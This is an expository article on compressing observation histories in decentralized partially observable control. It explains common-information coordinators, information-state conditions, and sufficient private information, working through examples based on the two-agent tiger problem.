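# Information state embeddings: compressing observation histories in decentralized control

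## The problem: a record that never stops growing

Decentralized control is the study of how several decision-makers, called agents, can steer one changing system when each sees only part of it. The agents may be robots pushing a box, routers forwarding packets, or a medical aircraft and a ship that must pick up a patient together while their radio link comes and goes. They share a goal, but they have no common view of the situation and often cannot communicate.

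An agent in this position can make up for a poor view by remembering. It can learn much more from ten noisy readings, together with what it was doing when it took them, than from one. So in principle the best action depends on everything the agent has seen and done so far, and this record gets longer at every step. An *information state embedding* is a fixed-size summary that the agent keeps in place of the record. *Information State Embedding in Partially Observable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed it for teams, building on older work about the easier case of what a single agent has to remember.

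### One agent with a partial view

The basic model runs in steps, and the number of steps is the *horizon*. At each step the world is in some *state*, and the agent takes an *action* and receives a numerical *reward*. The state then changes at random, with odds that depend only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation the agent can face, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. If the agent sees the state, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP), and the agent needs no memory, because the current state determines the odds of everything that follows. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the state is hidden. The agent gets only an *observation*, such as a sensor reading, which depends on the state but may not identify it.

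A standard toy problem has an agent standing in front of two doors. Behind one is a tiger and behind the other a treasure, with even odds. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. If it listens, it hears the tiger on the left or on the right, and the sound comes from the correct side 85% of the time. Suppose that listening costs 1, the treasure is worth 10, the tiger costs 100, and the agent has three steps. (After a door opens, the tiger and the treasure take new random places and the game goes on.)

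This can be solved by starting at the last step, where the agent has no later steps to consider. If it has heard two sounds from the left by then, it can be 97% sure that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door has an average reward of about 6.7, and listening has a reward of −1, so it opens the door. If its two sounds disagree, the odds are back to even and it does best to listen, for −1. At the second step, the agent has heard one sound. Opening a door then has an average reward of −6.5, even before counting the loss at the last step. Listening has an immediate reward of −1 and brings a matching second sound with probability 0.745, so it is worth about 3.7 in total. At the first step the agent knows nothing. Listening has a reward of −1 and leads to the 3.7, so the whole game is worth about 2.7.

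This method is *dynamic programming*, and the numbers it produces along the way (6.7, 3.7, 2.7) are values of the *value function*: the total future reward to expect from a given point. For a history h at step t, the general recursion is

V_t(h) = max over actions a of E[ reward now + V_{t+1}(h followed by a and the next observation) ],

with V equal to zero once the horizon has passed. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, write down this recursion over full histories, but they do not recommend anyone compute it, since it needs a separate value for every possible history. They use it as the reference against which to compare cheaper methods.

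In the tiger calculation the history quietly dropped out. What mattered was the odds on where the tiger was, and an agent that heard left then right had the same odds as one that heard right then left. This works for every POMDP. The *belief* is the probability distribution over the hidden state, given everything the agent has seen and done, and an agent that acts on its belief loses nothing compared with one that keeps the whole history. The agent can also update its belief step by step. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is proportional to

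P(o | s′, a) × Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum updates the old belief b to account for possible changes of state. The factor in front gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. The agent then rescales the results so they add up to one.

Both probabilities in that formula come from the model of the system, and the agent must know them in advance. Someone who does not know that the sound is right 85% of the time cannot calculate the 97% after hearing two sounds from the left. Subramanian and colleagues stress that this limits the use of beliefs in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error in a system it does not know. Such an agent has a history but cannot compute the belief from it.

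### Several agents with different records

In a *decentralized* POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, several agents act on the same hidden state. At each step every agent picks its own action, and the combined actions influence how the state changes and yield one reward shared by the whole team. Each agent then gets its own observation. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) assumes that planning happens centrally beforehand, using the full model, and that each agent then carries out its part alone. The agents therefore know each other's policies while they act, but not each other's observations. They also don't see the rewards while they act, because a reward could reveal something about the hidden state, and the model is supposed to include everything an agent learns in its observations.

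The model suits cases where explicit communication is impossible. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) lists uses in drone formation flight, maritime traffic and wildfire surveillance.

An agent's *history* is everything it has observed and done so far. *Common information* is the part that every agent knows, such as a public broadcast, and *private information* is the part that the other agents do not know. For example, if a team shares all its readings and actions with a delay of five steps, everything older than that is common and the most recent steps are private. In the plain Dec-POMDP, the agents share nothing while they act, so each agent's entire history is private.

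The belief that works for a single agent fails in two ways when there are several. First, updating it requires the actions and observations of all the agents, and each agent has only its own. Second, even a correct belief about the state would not be enough, because an agent's best action depends on what its teammates are about to do, which depends on what they have seen. Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part I*, describe each agent as needing a view of the hidden state, of the other agents' information, and of how the others will act from then on. The view of the other agents' information is the hardest to maintain, because that information keeps growing.

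### Two agents and a tiger

Nair, Tambe and colleagues, in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (2003), turned the tiger problem into one for a team, and it has been a standard test ever since. Two agents stand in front of the same two doors. Each can open the left door, open the right door or listen, and neither sees what the other does. If both listen, the tiger stays where it is and each agent hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and both agents hear a random sound that means nothing. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, give the same rewards from a public collection of test problems:

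| What the two agents do | Reward to the team |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| Both open the tiger door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| One opens the tiger door, the other listens | −101 |

The rewards favour acting together, even when the agents are wrong, but this is hard for agents that have heard different things. Suppose both agents have listened twice, and one heard the tiger on the left both times. That agent is 97% sure the tiger is on the left, but there is only a 70% chance that its partner also heard two sounds from the left. There is a 25.5% chance that the partner heard one sound from each side, and a 4% chance that it heard two from the right and is equally confident of the opposite.

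The best plan for a horizon of three steps is still simple. Both agents listen twice, and at the third step each opens a door if its two sounds agree and listens again if they do not. The expected total reward is about 5.19. About 3% of the time, the two agents open different doors and lose 100.

Longer games are harder, partly because the game restarts without any signal to the agents. Al-Husseini and colleagues point out, for a variant of the problem, that an agent listening while its partner opens a door does not learn that the tiger has moved. The sounds it heard before are now worthless, but it cannot learn this from anything it hears later. Whether it should discard them depends on how likely its partner was to open a door, and therefore on what its partner had heard.

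### How fast the record grows

With 2 possible observations and 3 possible actions, an agent that has made t observations and taken t−1 actions has one of 2^t × 3^(t−1) possible histories. The number grows sixfold with each step, from 2 at the first to 72 at the third, 20,155,392 at the tenth, and about 1.2 × 10^15 at the twentieth. This count follows Mao and colleagues, who let an agent observe something before its first action. In the tiger problem the first sound comes after the first action, so the count at the third decision is 36 instead of 72, but it still grows sixfold with each step.

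An agent with a deterministic policy can work out its past actions from its past observations, so it need only remember the observations. The number of possible histories is then 2^t, or 1,024 at the tenth step, which is still exponential growth. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is always optimal for a finite horizon, so a planner with a full model can leave the actions out of the record. A learner may not be able to, because an agent with only a rough idea of the state can sometimes do better by randomizing. Mao and colleagues allow random policies for this reason, and the past actions then have to stay in the record.

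The number of policies grows much faster still, because a policy assigns an action to every history. In the tiger problem, Karabulut and Braun count 27 deterministic policies per agent for a horizon of two. For a horizon of three there are 2,187, and for a horizon of five about 6 × 10^14. A planner that tries every combination for the two agents has to check the square of each number.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) showed that there is little hope, in general, of a clever alternative to trying everything. The paper considers whether a given Dec-POMDP, with a horizon shorter than the number of states, has a joint policy that reaches a given total reward. It proves that this problem is *NEXP-complete* for two or more agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in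 exponential time, even though the solution may itself be exponentially long. "Complete" means that the problem is in this class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it.

Therefore, no algorithm can solve every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, a result that does not depend on any unproved conjecture. The worst cases very likely take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially, though this has not been proved. By contrast, MDPs can be solved in polynomial time, and exact methods for finite-horizon POMDPs take exponential time. With an infinite horizon, the Dec-POMDP is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs.

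The proof shows how memory makes the problem hard. It starts from a puzzle about covering a huge grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. The environment picks two squares of the grid at random and reveals the position of one square to each agent, one binary digit at a time. Each agent must then name a tile for its square, and the team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to one correct tiling. The agents cannot communicate, so they can be sure of never losing only if both hold the same complete solution to the puzzle. Only an agent's own record of the digits contains the position of its square, because storing the positions in the hidden state would take far too many states. An agent that forgets some of the digits will therefore generally name the wrong tile.

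So some problems have no short summary that works. The theorem concerns exact solutions in the worst case, though, and many problems are easier than the tiling problem. In the tiger problem, as long as both agents only listen, an agent can ignore the order of its sounds and keep only the number of lefts minus rights. After ten sounds, this tally has 11 possible values, compared with 1,024 possible sequences, and it supports equally good decisions. But the tally stops working as soon as either agent may have opened a door, and it had to be found by someone who understood the problem.

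Mao and colleagues want each agent to keep a summary of its private information that stays the same size however long the game lasts. A learning algorithm should find this summary from data, without being given the model. Decisions based on the summary should be nearly as good as decisions based on the full history, with a known limit on how much reward the team loses.

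## Step one: treat the team as one planner

Agents that have seen different things can share a belief only if they base it solely on information they all have. The *common information approach* uses that shared belief to plan for the team. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) presented the approach in general form in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*. Researchers had previously solved several special cases by separate methods.

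In the opening example, two agents each act once. Both see a public signal, each also sees a private signal, and every signal and action has two possible values. A policy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of public and private signal, so each agent has 2^4 = 16 policies and there are 256 pairs to compare.

An imaginary *coordinator* sees only the public signal. Because the right actions may depend on the private signals, it gives each agent a *prescription*, a rule that assigns an action to each possible value of the agent's private information. Each agent has four possible prescriptions here, so there are 16 pairs for each value of the public signal. The expected reward is a sum with a separate part for each value, so the coordinator can choose the best pair for each value separately. It compares 16 + 16 = 32 pairs instead of 256, and the plan it finds is just as good.

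### The coordinator's problem

With many steps, the same thing happens at each one:

1. Each agent's information divides into a common part and a private part.
2. The coordinator, who knows only the common part, chooses a prescription for each agent.
3. Each agent applies its prescription to its private information and takes the resulting action.
4. The state changes and the agents get new observations. Depending on how the agents communicate, some private information may become common.

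Kao and Subramanian (2021) point out in *Common Information based Approximate State Representations in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the coordinator's calculation uses only what every agent knows, so each agent can do it alone and the team doesn't need an actual coordinator. The agents all reach the same answer as long as they have agreed beforehand how to break ties. Each agent then knows the exact rule each teammate is following, but not the private information the teammate is applying it to.

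The coordinator is a single decision-maker with a partial view, so its problem is a POMDP:

| Part of a POMDP | What it is for the coordinator |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | The state of the environment and the private information of every agent |
| Action | One prescription for each agent |
| Observation | The information that has just become common |
| Belief | The probability of each hidden state, given the common information |

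The hidden state has to include the private information because the agents' actions depend on it. The environment's state, the private information and the prescriptions together determine the actions, and therefore the probabilities of everything that follows. Nayyar and colleagues also show that the belief can leave out each agent's newest observation, since its probability follows from the state.

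The coordinator updates its belief much as a single agent does. It rules out the hidden states that do not fit the newly shared information, rescales the rest, and allows for possible changes of state. Writing b for the belief, the dynamic program is

V_t(b) = max over sets of prescriptions of E[ reward now + V_{t+1}(next belief) | b ].

This is the single-agent recursion with the belief in place of the history and prescriptions in place of actions. Some optimal policy therefore has each agent act only on its private information and the coordinator's belief, so the agents can discard the rest of the common record.

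### The tiger with a one-step delay

For example, suppose the two-agent tiger problem lasts three steps, the agents tell each other every sound and action one step late, and both listen in the first two steps. At the third step, they both know the first pair of sounds, and each has one newer sound of its own. The hidden state combines the tiger's position with each agent's newer sound, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible values. A prescription assigns one of three actions to "heard left" and one to "heard right", so each agent has 3^2 = 9 possible prescriptions, which makes 81 pairs.

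If both of the first sounds came from the left, the coordinator's belief that the tiger is on the left is 97%. The best of the 81 pairs has both agents open the right-hand door whatever they have just heard, for an expected reward of about 17.9. If each agent instead listens when its new sound came from the right, the expected reward is only 15.3. If the first sounds disagree, the odds are even and both agents should listen again, for an expected reward of −2.

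The plan is worth about 8.8, including the two rounds of listening, compared with 5.19 when the agents share nothing. It does better because agents that act on the same belief never open different doors. The newest sound does not affect the decision.

### Why the two problems have the same value

A team policy gives an agent's action as a function of common and private information. Fixing the common information leaves a function of private information alone, which is a prescription. So any team policy can be converted into a coordinator policy that maps common information to prescriptions, and vice versa.

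To prove that the two versions earn the same average reward, Nayyar and colleagues run both with the same random draws for the starting state and all the noise. The first observations are identical, so the first actions are too. The next state and everything the agents remember are then identical, and so on to the last step. Both versions get the same total reward in every run, so their averages are equal. The best policy for the coordinator is therefore also the best policy for the team. Subramanian and colleagues restate the result for policies that choose actions at random.

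This guarantee is stronger than what the team would get by improving one agent at a time. Suppose the two tiger agents have heard nothing, have one step left, and both plan to open the left door. The expected reward is −15. If one agent switches to listening, the reward falls to −46, and if it switches to the other door, the reward falls to −100. Neither agent can improve the reward alone, but if both listened it would rise to −2. The coordinator avoids this problem because it chooses all the prescriptions together.

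### What partial history sharing requires

The conversion to a POMDP depends on how information moves between the agents. Nayyar and colleagues call the pattern it needs *partial history sharing*, and it has two conditions:

- **Common information only accumulates.** Whatever every agent knows now, every agent will know later. If the agents could forget common information, the coordinator could not update its belief from one step to the next.
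- **Private information updates on its own.** An agent's next private information depends only on its current private information, its latest action and its next observation, by a rule set in advance. If the rule also used the common information, the hidden state would have to contain the whole common record and would grow with it.

Under these conditions, an agent may forget private information as long as it does so by the set rule. Subramanian and colleagues point out that the second condition also means compressing the common information cannot affect how private information updates.

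### Where the difficulty remains

The conversion does not make the general problem any easier to solve, because the difficulty moves into the number of prescriptions. A deterministic prescription picks an action for every possible value of an agent's private information. With 3 actions and n possible values, there are 3^n of them. When the agents share nothing, n is the number of possible histories. For the agent of the earlier count, with 2 possible observations and 3 actions:

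| Step | Possible histories | Deterministic prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 | 531,441 |
| 3 | 72 | 3^72, about 2 × 10^34 |
| 4 | 432 | 3^432, about 10^206 |

A planner with a full model can leave past actions out of the record, which reduces the third figure to 3^8 = 6,561. But the count still reaches 3^1,024 by the tenth step.

The belief also becomes unmanageable, because it must include a probability for every combination of the state and the agents' private information. With two states and two such agents, that is 2 × 72 × 72 = 10,368 numbers at the third step and about 8 × 10^14 at the tenth.

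Mao and colleagues considered and rejected giving the coordinator one of the summaries developed for single agents, even though the coordinator has an ordinary POMDP. The coordinator's history consists of common information, so a summary of it compresses only the common part. The prescriptions would still have to cover every possible private history, and the plain Dec-POMDP has no common information to compress.

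Mao and colleagues therefore compress each agent's private information into a summary and define the prescriptions on that summary. If the summary has five possible values, an agent has 3^5 = 243 deterministic prescriptions at every step. Two agents have 59,049 pairs, few enough for a computer to check them all. The belief also shrinks to 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 numbers. Kao and Subramanian describe the same compression as a reduction in the set of actions the coordinator can choose from.

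Planning can still be hard when prescriptions are small. Choosing the best combination for even a single step is NP-hard in general, as Liu, You and Zhang (2026) note in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five-valued summaries, each agent has 243 possible prescriptions, so ten agents have 243^10 combinations, or about 7 × 10^23.

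The coordinator's belief, like a single agent's, requires the model, which a learner does not have. Garrido-Merchán (2026) warns in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a conversion can be exact for planning and still be unusable for learning. A team that learns by trial and error therefore also needs a substitute for the coordinator's belief.

### What each sharing pattern leaves private

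The amount of private information to compress depends on what the agents tell each other. The table compares six communication patterns for the same agent. For each pattern, the number of deterministic prescriptions is 3 raised to the power of the count in the table.

| What the agents share | What stays private | Possible values at step 3 | At step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent's whole history | 72 | 20,155,392 |
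| Actions only | All its observations | 8 | 1,024 |
| Everything, every five steps | Whatever has happened since the last exchange | 72 | 2,592 |
| Everything, two steps late | The last two observations and the action between them | 12 | 12 |
| Everything, one step late | The newest observation | 2 | 2 |
| Everything, at once | Nothing | 1 | 1 |

If the agents share everything immediately, a prescription is just an action and the team is in effect a single agent. With a fixed delay, the private information stops growing, but a long delay can still leave far too much of it. A delay of five steps leaves 2,592 possible values, and so 3^2,592 prescriptions. With periodic sharing, the private information grows between exchanges, then shrinks back to a single observation.

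When the agents share only their actions, each agent's private information keeps growing, so Nayyar and colleagues exclude this pattern when they extend their results to an infinite horizon. Shared actions still carry some information about private observations, because everyone knows the prescription behind them. If the prescription was to open the right-hand door only after hearing the tiger twice on the left, an agent that opens it reveals that it heard the tiger twice on the left. What the coordinator learns from an action therefore depends on the prescriptions it gave earlier.

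Sharing can differ in each direction. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, give the example of network routing, where packets reach different hosts with different delays. If one host's observations reach the other at once, that host has no private information, and only the other host needs a summary.

However, information that the agents share moves from their private records to the common record. Liu and Zhang prove that if the agents remember all their own observations and actions, the number of possible common records times the number of possible private ones grows exponentially under any sharing pattern, so sharing only affects which of the two numbers grows. For two agents of the kind in the table, the product is at least 36^9, or about 10^14, at the tenth step.

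It is still usually better for the common record to grow. If the planner handles each possible common record separately, its work grows in proportion to their number, whereas the number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the number of private records. A long common record is also easier to shorten. Liu and Zhang keep only its most recent part, and show that this gives good plans in *quasi-polynomial* time (only slightly worse than polynomial) for several standard information-sharing patterns, including the one-step delay. They assume that the agents' combined observations are informative enough to tell different beliefs about the state apart. Much of their analysis concerns equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing its policy alone, as with the two agents who open the same door blindly. To find the best plan for the team, they need further assumptions about the problem.

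### When the agents choose what to share

These patterns are all set in advance, but communication uses resources, so a team may want to decide as it goes what is worth sending. *Coordinated Communication and Inventory Optimization in Multi-Retailer Supply Chains* (2025) applies the coordinator to shops that decide when to tell each other their demand figures. It names the large number of prescriptions as one obstacle to an exact solution.

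In the model of Liu and colleagues, each agent begins every step by choosing some of its private information to share. Sharing makes that information common but carries a penalty. The agents then act. The amount of private information isn't fixed by the problem, because the team can reduce it by sharing more. A summary therefore has to work for whatever information the agents have so far chosen not to share.

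If an agent can decide whether to share based on its private observations, its teammates also have to work out what its silence means. Liu and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is then NP-hard, even in a class of problems with favourable information patterns. They therefore let the choice of what to send depend only on common information. The agents can still send private observations, but the coordinator can decide which ones without using prescriptions.

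They tested their method on the two-agent tiger problem and on Grid3x3, another small benchmark. The agents always shared everything one step late and could pay to share more. The experiments used 20 random seeds, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 per step. These are the average totals for ten steps, after subtracting the cost of communication:

| Extra sharing | Tiger | Grid3x3 |
|---|---|---|
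| None | 3.31 | 0.73 |
| Cost of 0.1 per item | 3.37 | 0.73 |
| Cost of 0.05 per item | 3.51 | 0.90 |
| Cost of 0.01 per item | 3.69 | 1.03 |
| Full sharing, free | 3.87 | 0.15 |

In the tiger problem, the team did better when the communication cost was lower. On the grid, the agents did no extra sharing at the highest communication cost. Full sharing at no cost gave the best result over four steps (0.48, compared with 0.14 for no extra sharing) but the worst over ten. An ideal planner could not do worse with extra information, because it could ignore it, so the drop must come from the method. Sharing more leaves less private information to compress, but it lengthens the common record, which the method also has to compress. That record is longest when the agents share everything, which is a likely cause of the drop.

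## Step two: what a summary must predict to lose nothing

To compress its private information, an agent has to treat some different histories as the same. In the tiger problem, an agent that keeps only the number of lefts minus rights cannot tell "left, right" from "right, left", so it acts the same way after both. Treating them the same is harmless if both histories call for the same action now and offer the same prospects later. Two conditions on the summary guarantee this for a single agent, but a team needs four because each agent also has to predict its teammates.

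### Two conditions for one agent

Subramanian and colleagues state the conditions without assuming a hidden state. They treat the environment as a box that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards, which may depend on everything that has gone in so far. A compression function σ turns each history h into a summary σ(h). The summary is an *information state* if two equations hold at every step, for every history h and every action a:

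- (P1) E[reward | h, a] = E[reward | σ(h), a]
- (P2) P(next summary | h, a) = P(next summary | σ(h), a)

P1 means that the summary gives the same expected reward as the history, and P2 means that it also gives the same probabilities for the next summary. Two histories can therefore share a summary only if every action has the same expected reward after both and the same probability of leading to each possible next summary. The equations cover even bad actions, because a planner has to be able to identify them as bad. The agent's policy does not appear in the equations because, given the history and the action, the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the environment.

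In the one-agent tiger problem, the count of lefts minus rights meets both conditions, provided that the agent sets it back to zero whenever it opens a door. The sounds are correct 85% of the time, so each sound from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Each sound from the right divides them by the same number. The order makes no difference, so the count determines the belief, and the belief determines the rest:

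| Count | Chance that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door | Chance that the next sound is from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 0.829 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | 0.846 |

P1 requires the third column. P2 requires the last column, since a sound from the left adds one to the count.

P2 requires a summary to keep information that is not useful yet. Suppose an agent sees a red or a blue light, then walks down a corridor where it sees nothing, and at the end has to press the button of the same colour. Take a summary that is blank in the corridor and shows the colour of the light at the end. It satisfies P1, because the reward in the corridor is zero whatever the colour was. But it fails P2 at the last step of the corridor, where the history determines whether the next summary will be "red" or "blue"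 and the blank summary gives even odds. No agent could use such a summary anyway, because it could not recover the colour from a blank.

### A stronger pair that is easier to check

P2 is awkward to check because it describes the summary in terms of itself. Subramanian and colleagues offer two conditions that can take its place:

- (P2a) The next summary is a function of the current summary, the action and the new observation.
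- (P2b) P(next observation | h, a) = P(next observation | σ(h), a)

P2a and P2b together imply P2. By P2b, the summary gives the correct probability of each possible observation. By P2a, each observation leads to one particular next summary. Adding up the probabilities of all the observations that lead to a given next summary therefore gives the correct probability of that summary.

The reverse does not hold, because an information state can fail P2b. Suppose a robot sees its own position and a television screen. Its position and action alone determine the reward and the probabilities of its next position, while each picture on the screen depends on the one before. The position satisfies P1 and P2, so it is an information state, but it fails P2b because it is not enough to predict the next picture. With 10 positions and 1,000 pictures, a summary that satisfies P2b may need 10,000 values,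 whereas the position needs 10.

Subramanian and colleagues connect this example to the noisy-TV problem, in which a learning agent wastes effort on unpredictable and irrelevant observations. The effort wasted under P2b depends on how much of what the agent sees is irrelevant. In the tiger problem none is wasted, since the only observations are the sounds.

### Why an information state loses nothing

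An agent with an information state can run the dynamic program on summaries instead of histories. Write V for the value function over histories, as before, and W for the one over summaries:

W_t(z) = max over actions a of E[ reward now + W_{t+1}(next summary) | z, a ],

with W equal to zero after the last step. Subramanian and colleagues prove that V_t(h) = W_t(σ(h)) for every history. The proof works backwards from the end:

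1. After the last step both functions are zero, so they agree.
2. Suppose they agree from step t+1 onwards. The value of taking action a after history h is the expected reward now plus the expected value of V at the next history.
3. Since the functions agree at step t+1, W at the next summary can stand in for V at the next history.
4. By P1, the expected reward now is the same whether the agent knows h or only σ(h).
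5. By P2, the odds of each next summary are also the same, and so is the expected value of W.
6. Every action therefore has the same value in both programs, so the best action does too, and the functions agree at step t.

Repeating steps 2 to 6 takes the argument back to the first time step. A policy that uses only the summary is therefore optimal if it always picks an action with the highest value in the smaller program. In the three-step tiger game, using counts gives the same values as using full histories, including the 2.7 at the start.

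The proof uses only the average reward. An earlier definition by Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, requires the summary to match the reward's whole probability distribution.

### One problem, several information states

Every problem has at least one information state, because the full history satisfies both conditions. A smaller one may not exist. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) points out that a compressed state of this kind need not be unique or as small as possible.

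For a POMDP, the belief is always an information state. If an agent sees the state with a delay, the last state it saw and its actions since that state occurred are enough. In a linear system with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, the mean of the belief is enough. Subramanian and colleagues also describe a machine whose wear can be seen only by paying for an inspection. One information state is the machine's condition just after its last inspection, repair or replacement, together with the time since then.

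This pair and the belief both lose nothing, but updating the belief requires the odds of the machine wearing out at each step. Someone who does not know those odds can still write down the last known condition and count the days. A learning algorithm can then find a good policy by trial and error.

Mahajan and Mannan give a similar example in which a device sends packets over a channel that is sometimes busy. The device learns the state of the channel only when it transmits. The probability that the channel is busy depends only on what the device found last time and how long ago that was, so it can track those two facts instead. The best policy then specifies how long to wait before transmitting again. In one case, the channel stays in the same state from one step to the next with probability 0.75, a delivered packet is worth 1, and a new packet arrives with probability 0.1. After finding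 the channel busy, the device should try again at the next step if a transmission costs 0.1, but wait until the seventh step if it costs 0.5.

### Where the idea came from

Control theorists used information states long before anyone defined them by P1 and P2. According to Subramanian and colleagues, Nerode defined a state in 1958 as a summary of the past that is sufficient to predict a system's outputs from its inputs. In 1965 Striebel defined sufficient statistics for optimal control in systems with a hidden state, and Kwakernaak gave the first informal definition of an information state, for controllers that adapt to an unknown system. Witsenhausen hinted in 1976 at a definition based on performance, like P1 and P2, in which a summary only has to be good enough to evaluate decisions. Mahajan and Mannan later stated the result about dynamic programming without a proof, and Subramanian and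 colleagues supplied one.

Researchers in machine learning developed a related idea, the *predictive state representation*, in the early 2000s. It summarizes the past through predictions of future observations, so a learner can build it from observations alone, without assuming a hidden state. It has to predict whole sequences of future observations, whereas P1 and P2 require predictions only one step ahead. Unlike an information state, it does not have to predict rewards.

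The second difference can make the agent perform worse. In the corridor, the agent sees the same blank walls whether the light was red or blue. If it does not observe its reward, a blank summary predicts every observation after the light perfectly and is easy to update, but the agent can only guess which button to press. Mao and colleagues cite this weakness as a reason to add a condition on rewards, and they extend the idea from one agent to several.

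### Four conditions for a team

In a team, the coordinator's belief can replace the common record, which leaves each agent's private information to summarize. Tavafoghi and colleagues give conditions under which such a summary loses nothing. They start with the case where all the teammates' actions are fixed in advance. Each agent can then treat its teammates as part of the environment, so the single-agent conditions carry over almost unchanged.

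Real teammates respond to what they see. Their private information affects what they do, and what they do can reveal some of their private information. Control theorists call this *signalling*. To allow for it, Tavafoghi and colleagues define *sufficient private information* by four conditions:

1. Each agent can compute its new summary from its old summary and the information it has just received.
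2. All the agents' summaries taken together, with the common information and the actions, give the same odds for everyone's next summaries and for the next common observation as the full private histories do.
3. An agent's own summary, with the common information, gives the same expected reward for every combination of actions as its full private history does.
4. An agent's own summary, with the common information, gives the same odds for the other agents' current summaries as its full private history does.

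The first three resemble P2a, P2 and P1. The second also covers the next common observation, because all the agents will use it to update the common belief and need consistent expectations of it. The fourth has no single-agent counterpart. A teammate chooses its action by applying a prescription to its summary, so predicting that action requires the probability of each summary the teammate might have.

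For example, suppose that two agents each press one of two buttons, and the team is rewarded if they press the same one. Beforehand, each gets a private reading of a coin toss, and each reading is correct 90% of the time. The coin doesn't affect the reward. If neither agent keeps its reading, all four conditions hold, and the team loses nothing because the agents can agree in advance to press the left button. If only the first agent keeps its reading, the fourth condition fails. The second agent could guess the first agent's summary correctly with probability 0.82 from its full history, but only with probability 0.5 from its blank summary. The conditions therefore apply to all the agents' summaries together, and nobody can check one agent's summary without knowing what the others keep.

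Once the agents have such summaries, the coordinator can plan with them instead of the private histories. Tavafoghi and colleagues prove that the resulting dynamic program gives the best plan for the team.

They also prove a more general result that covers agents with different goals. For any set of policies, there is another set that uses only the summaries and the common belief and gives every agent the same expected reward at every step. This requires a random signal that all the agents can see. They use it to generate a substitute for the discarded part of their records, with the same correlations between agents. A team with a shared goal doesn't need the signal, because picking a plan at random is never better than using the best of the possible plans.

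### Counting sounds with two agents

The count of lefts minus rights satisfies all four conditions in the two-agent tiger problem, as long as both agents only listen. After two sounds, an agent has a count of 2, 0 or −2. This is what each count implies:

| Own count | Chance that the tiger is on the left | Partner's count is 2 | Partner's count is 0 | Partner's count is −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
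| 2 | 0.970 | 0.701 | 0.255 | 0.044 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3725 | 0.255 | 0.3725 |
| −2 | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.255 | 0.701 |

If an agent has heard two lefts, its partner has also heard two lefts with probability 0.701. The tiger is on the left with probability 0.970, and in that case the partner hears two lefts with probability 0.85² = 0.7225. The tiger is on the right with probability 0.030, and then the partner hears two lefts with probability 0.15² = 0.0225. The total is 0.970 × 0.7225 + 0.030 × 0.0225 = 0.701. The agent's own sounds affect this calculation only through its belief, which depends only on its count, so the fourth condition holds.

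The other three conditions are quick to check. The first holds because a new sound changes the count by one. The second holds because the two counts added together determine the belief of someone who has heard everything, and that belief gives the odds of the next pair of sounds. The belief is 0.999 if both counts are 2, and 0.970 if one is 2 and the other is 0. The third holds because the expected reward of any pair of actions follows from the agent's belief.

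Kao and Subramanian use the count as an example of a summary that deliberately maps many histories to one value. After ten sounds, this reduces the number of deterministic prescriptions an agent has from 3^1,024 to 3^11 = 177,147.

### When the right summary depends on the policies

The count stops working once an agent may open a door. Suppose the first agent listens three times, whatever it hears. The second agent listens twice, then opens a door if its two sounds agree. They agree with probability 0.745, and then the tiger moves and the first agent's third sound means nothing. The first agent cannot tell whether this has happened. The table shows the correct belief that the tiger is on the left for two histories with a count of 1:

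| What the first agent heard | If the second agent only listens | If the second agent opens a door when its sounds agree |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right, left | 0.85 | 0.589 |
| Left, left, right | 0.85 | 0.537 |

The first agent has heard the same things in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from its partner's policy. The two histories no longer lead to the same belief, so they cannot share a summary. After two sounds from the left, a sound from the right is surprising, and a likely explanation is that the partner has opened a door. This makes the earlier sounds less relevant.

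A single agent doesn't have this problem, because its record contains its own actions and it knows whether it opened a door. Its belief depends on those actions but not on the policy that chose them. Tavafoghi and colleagues show that in a team, an agent's belief about the state and the others' private information still doesn't depend on its own policy, but generally depends on the other agents' policies. So their definition allows a summary and its update rule to depend on the policies the team has followed so far.

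Planning is harder with several controllers. Mahajan and Mannan explain that with a single controller, the expected future reward from a given information state and action does not depend on earlier policies, so a planner can work backwards and choose one action at a time. With several controllers, the expected future reward does depend on earlier policies, which a planner working backwards has not chosen yet. The coordinator avoids part of the difficulty by working out the best prescriptions for every common belief that could arise, whichever policies led to it.

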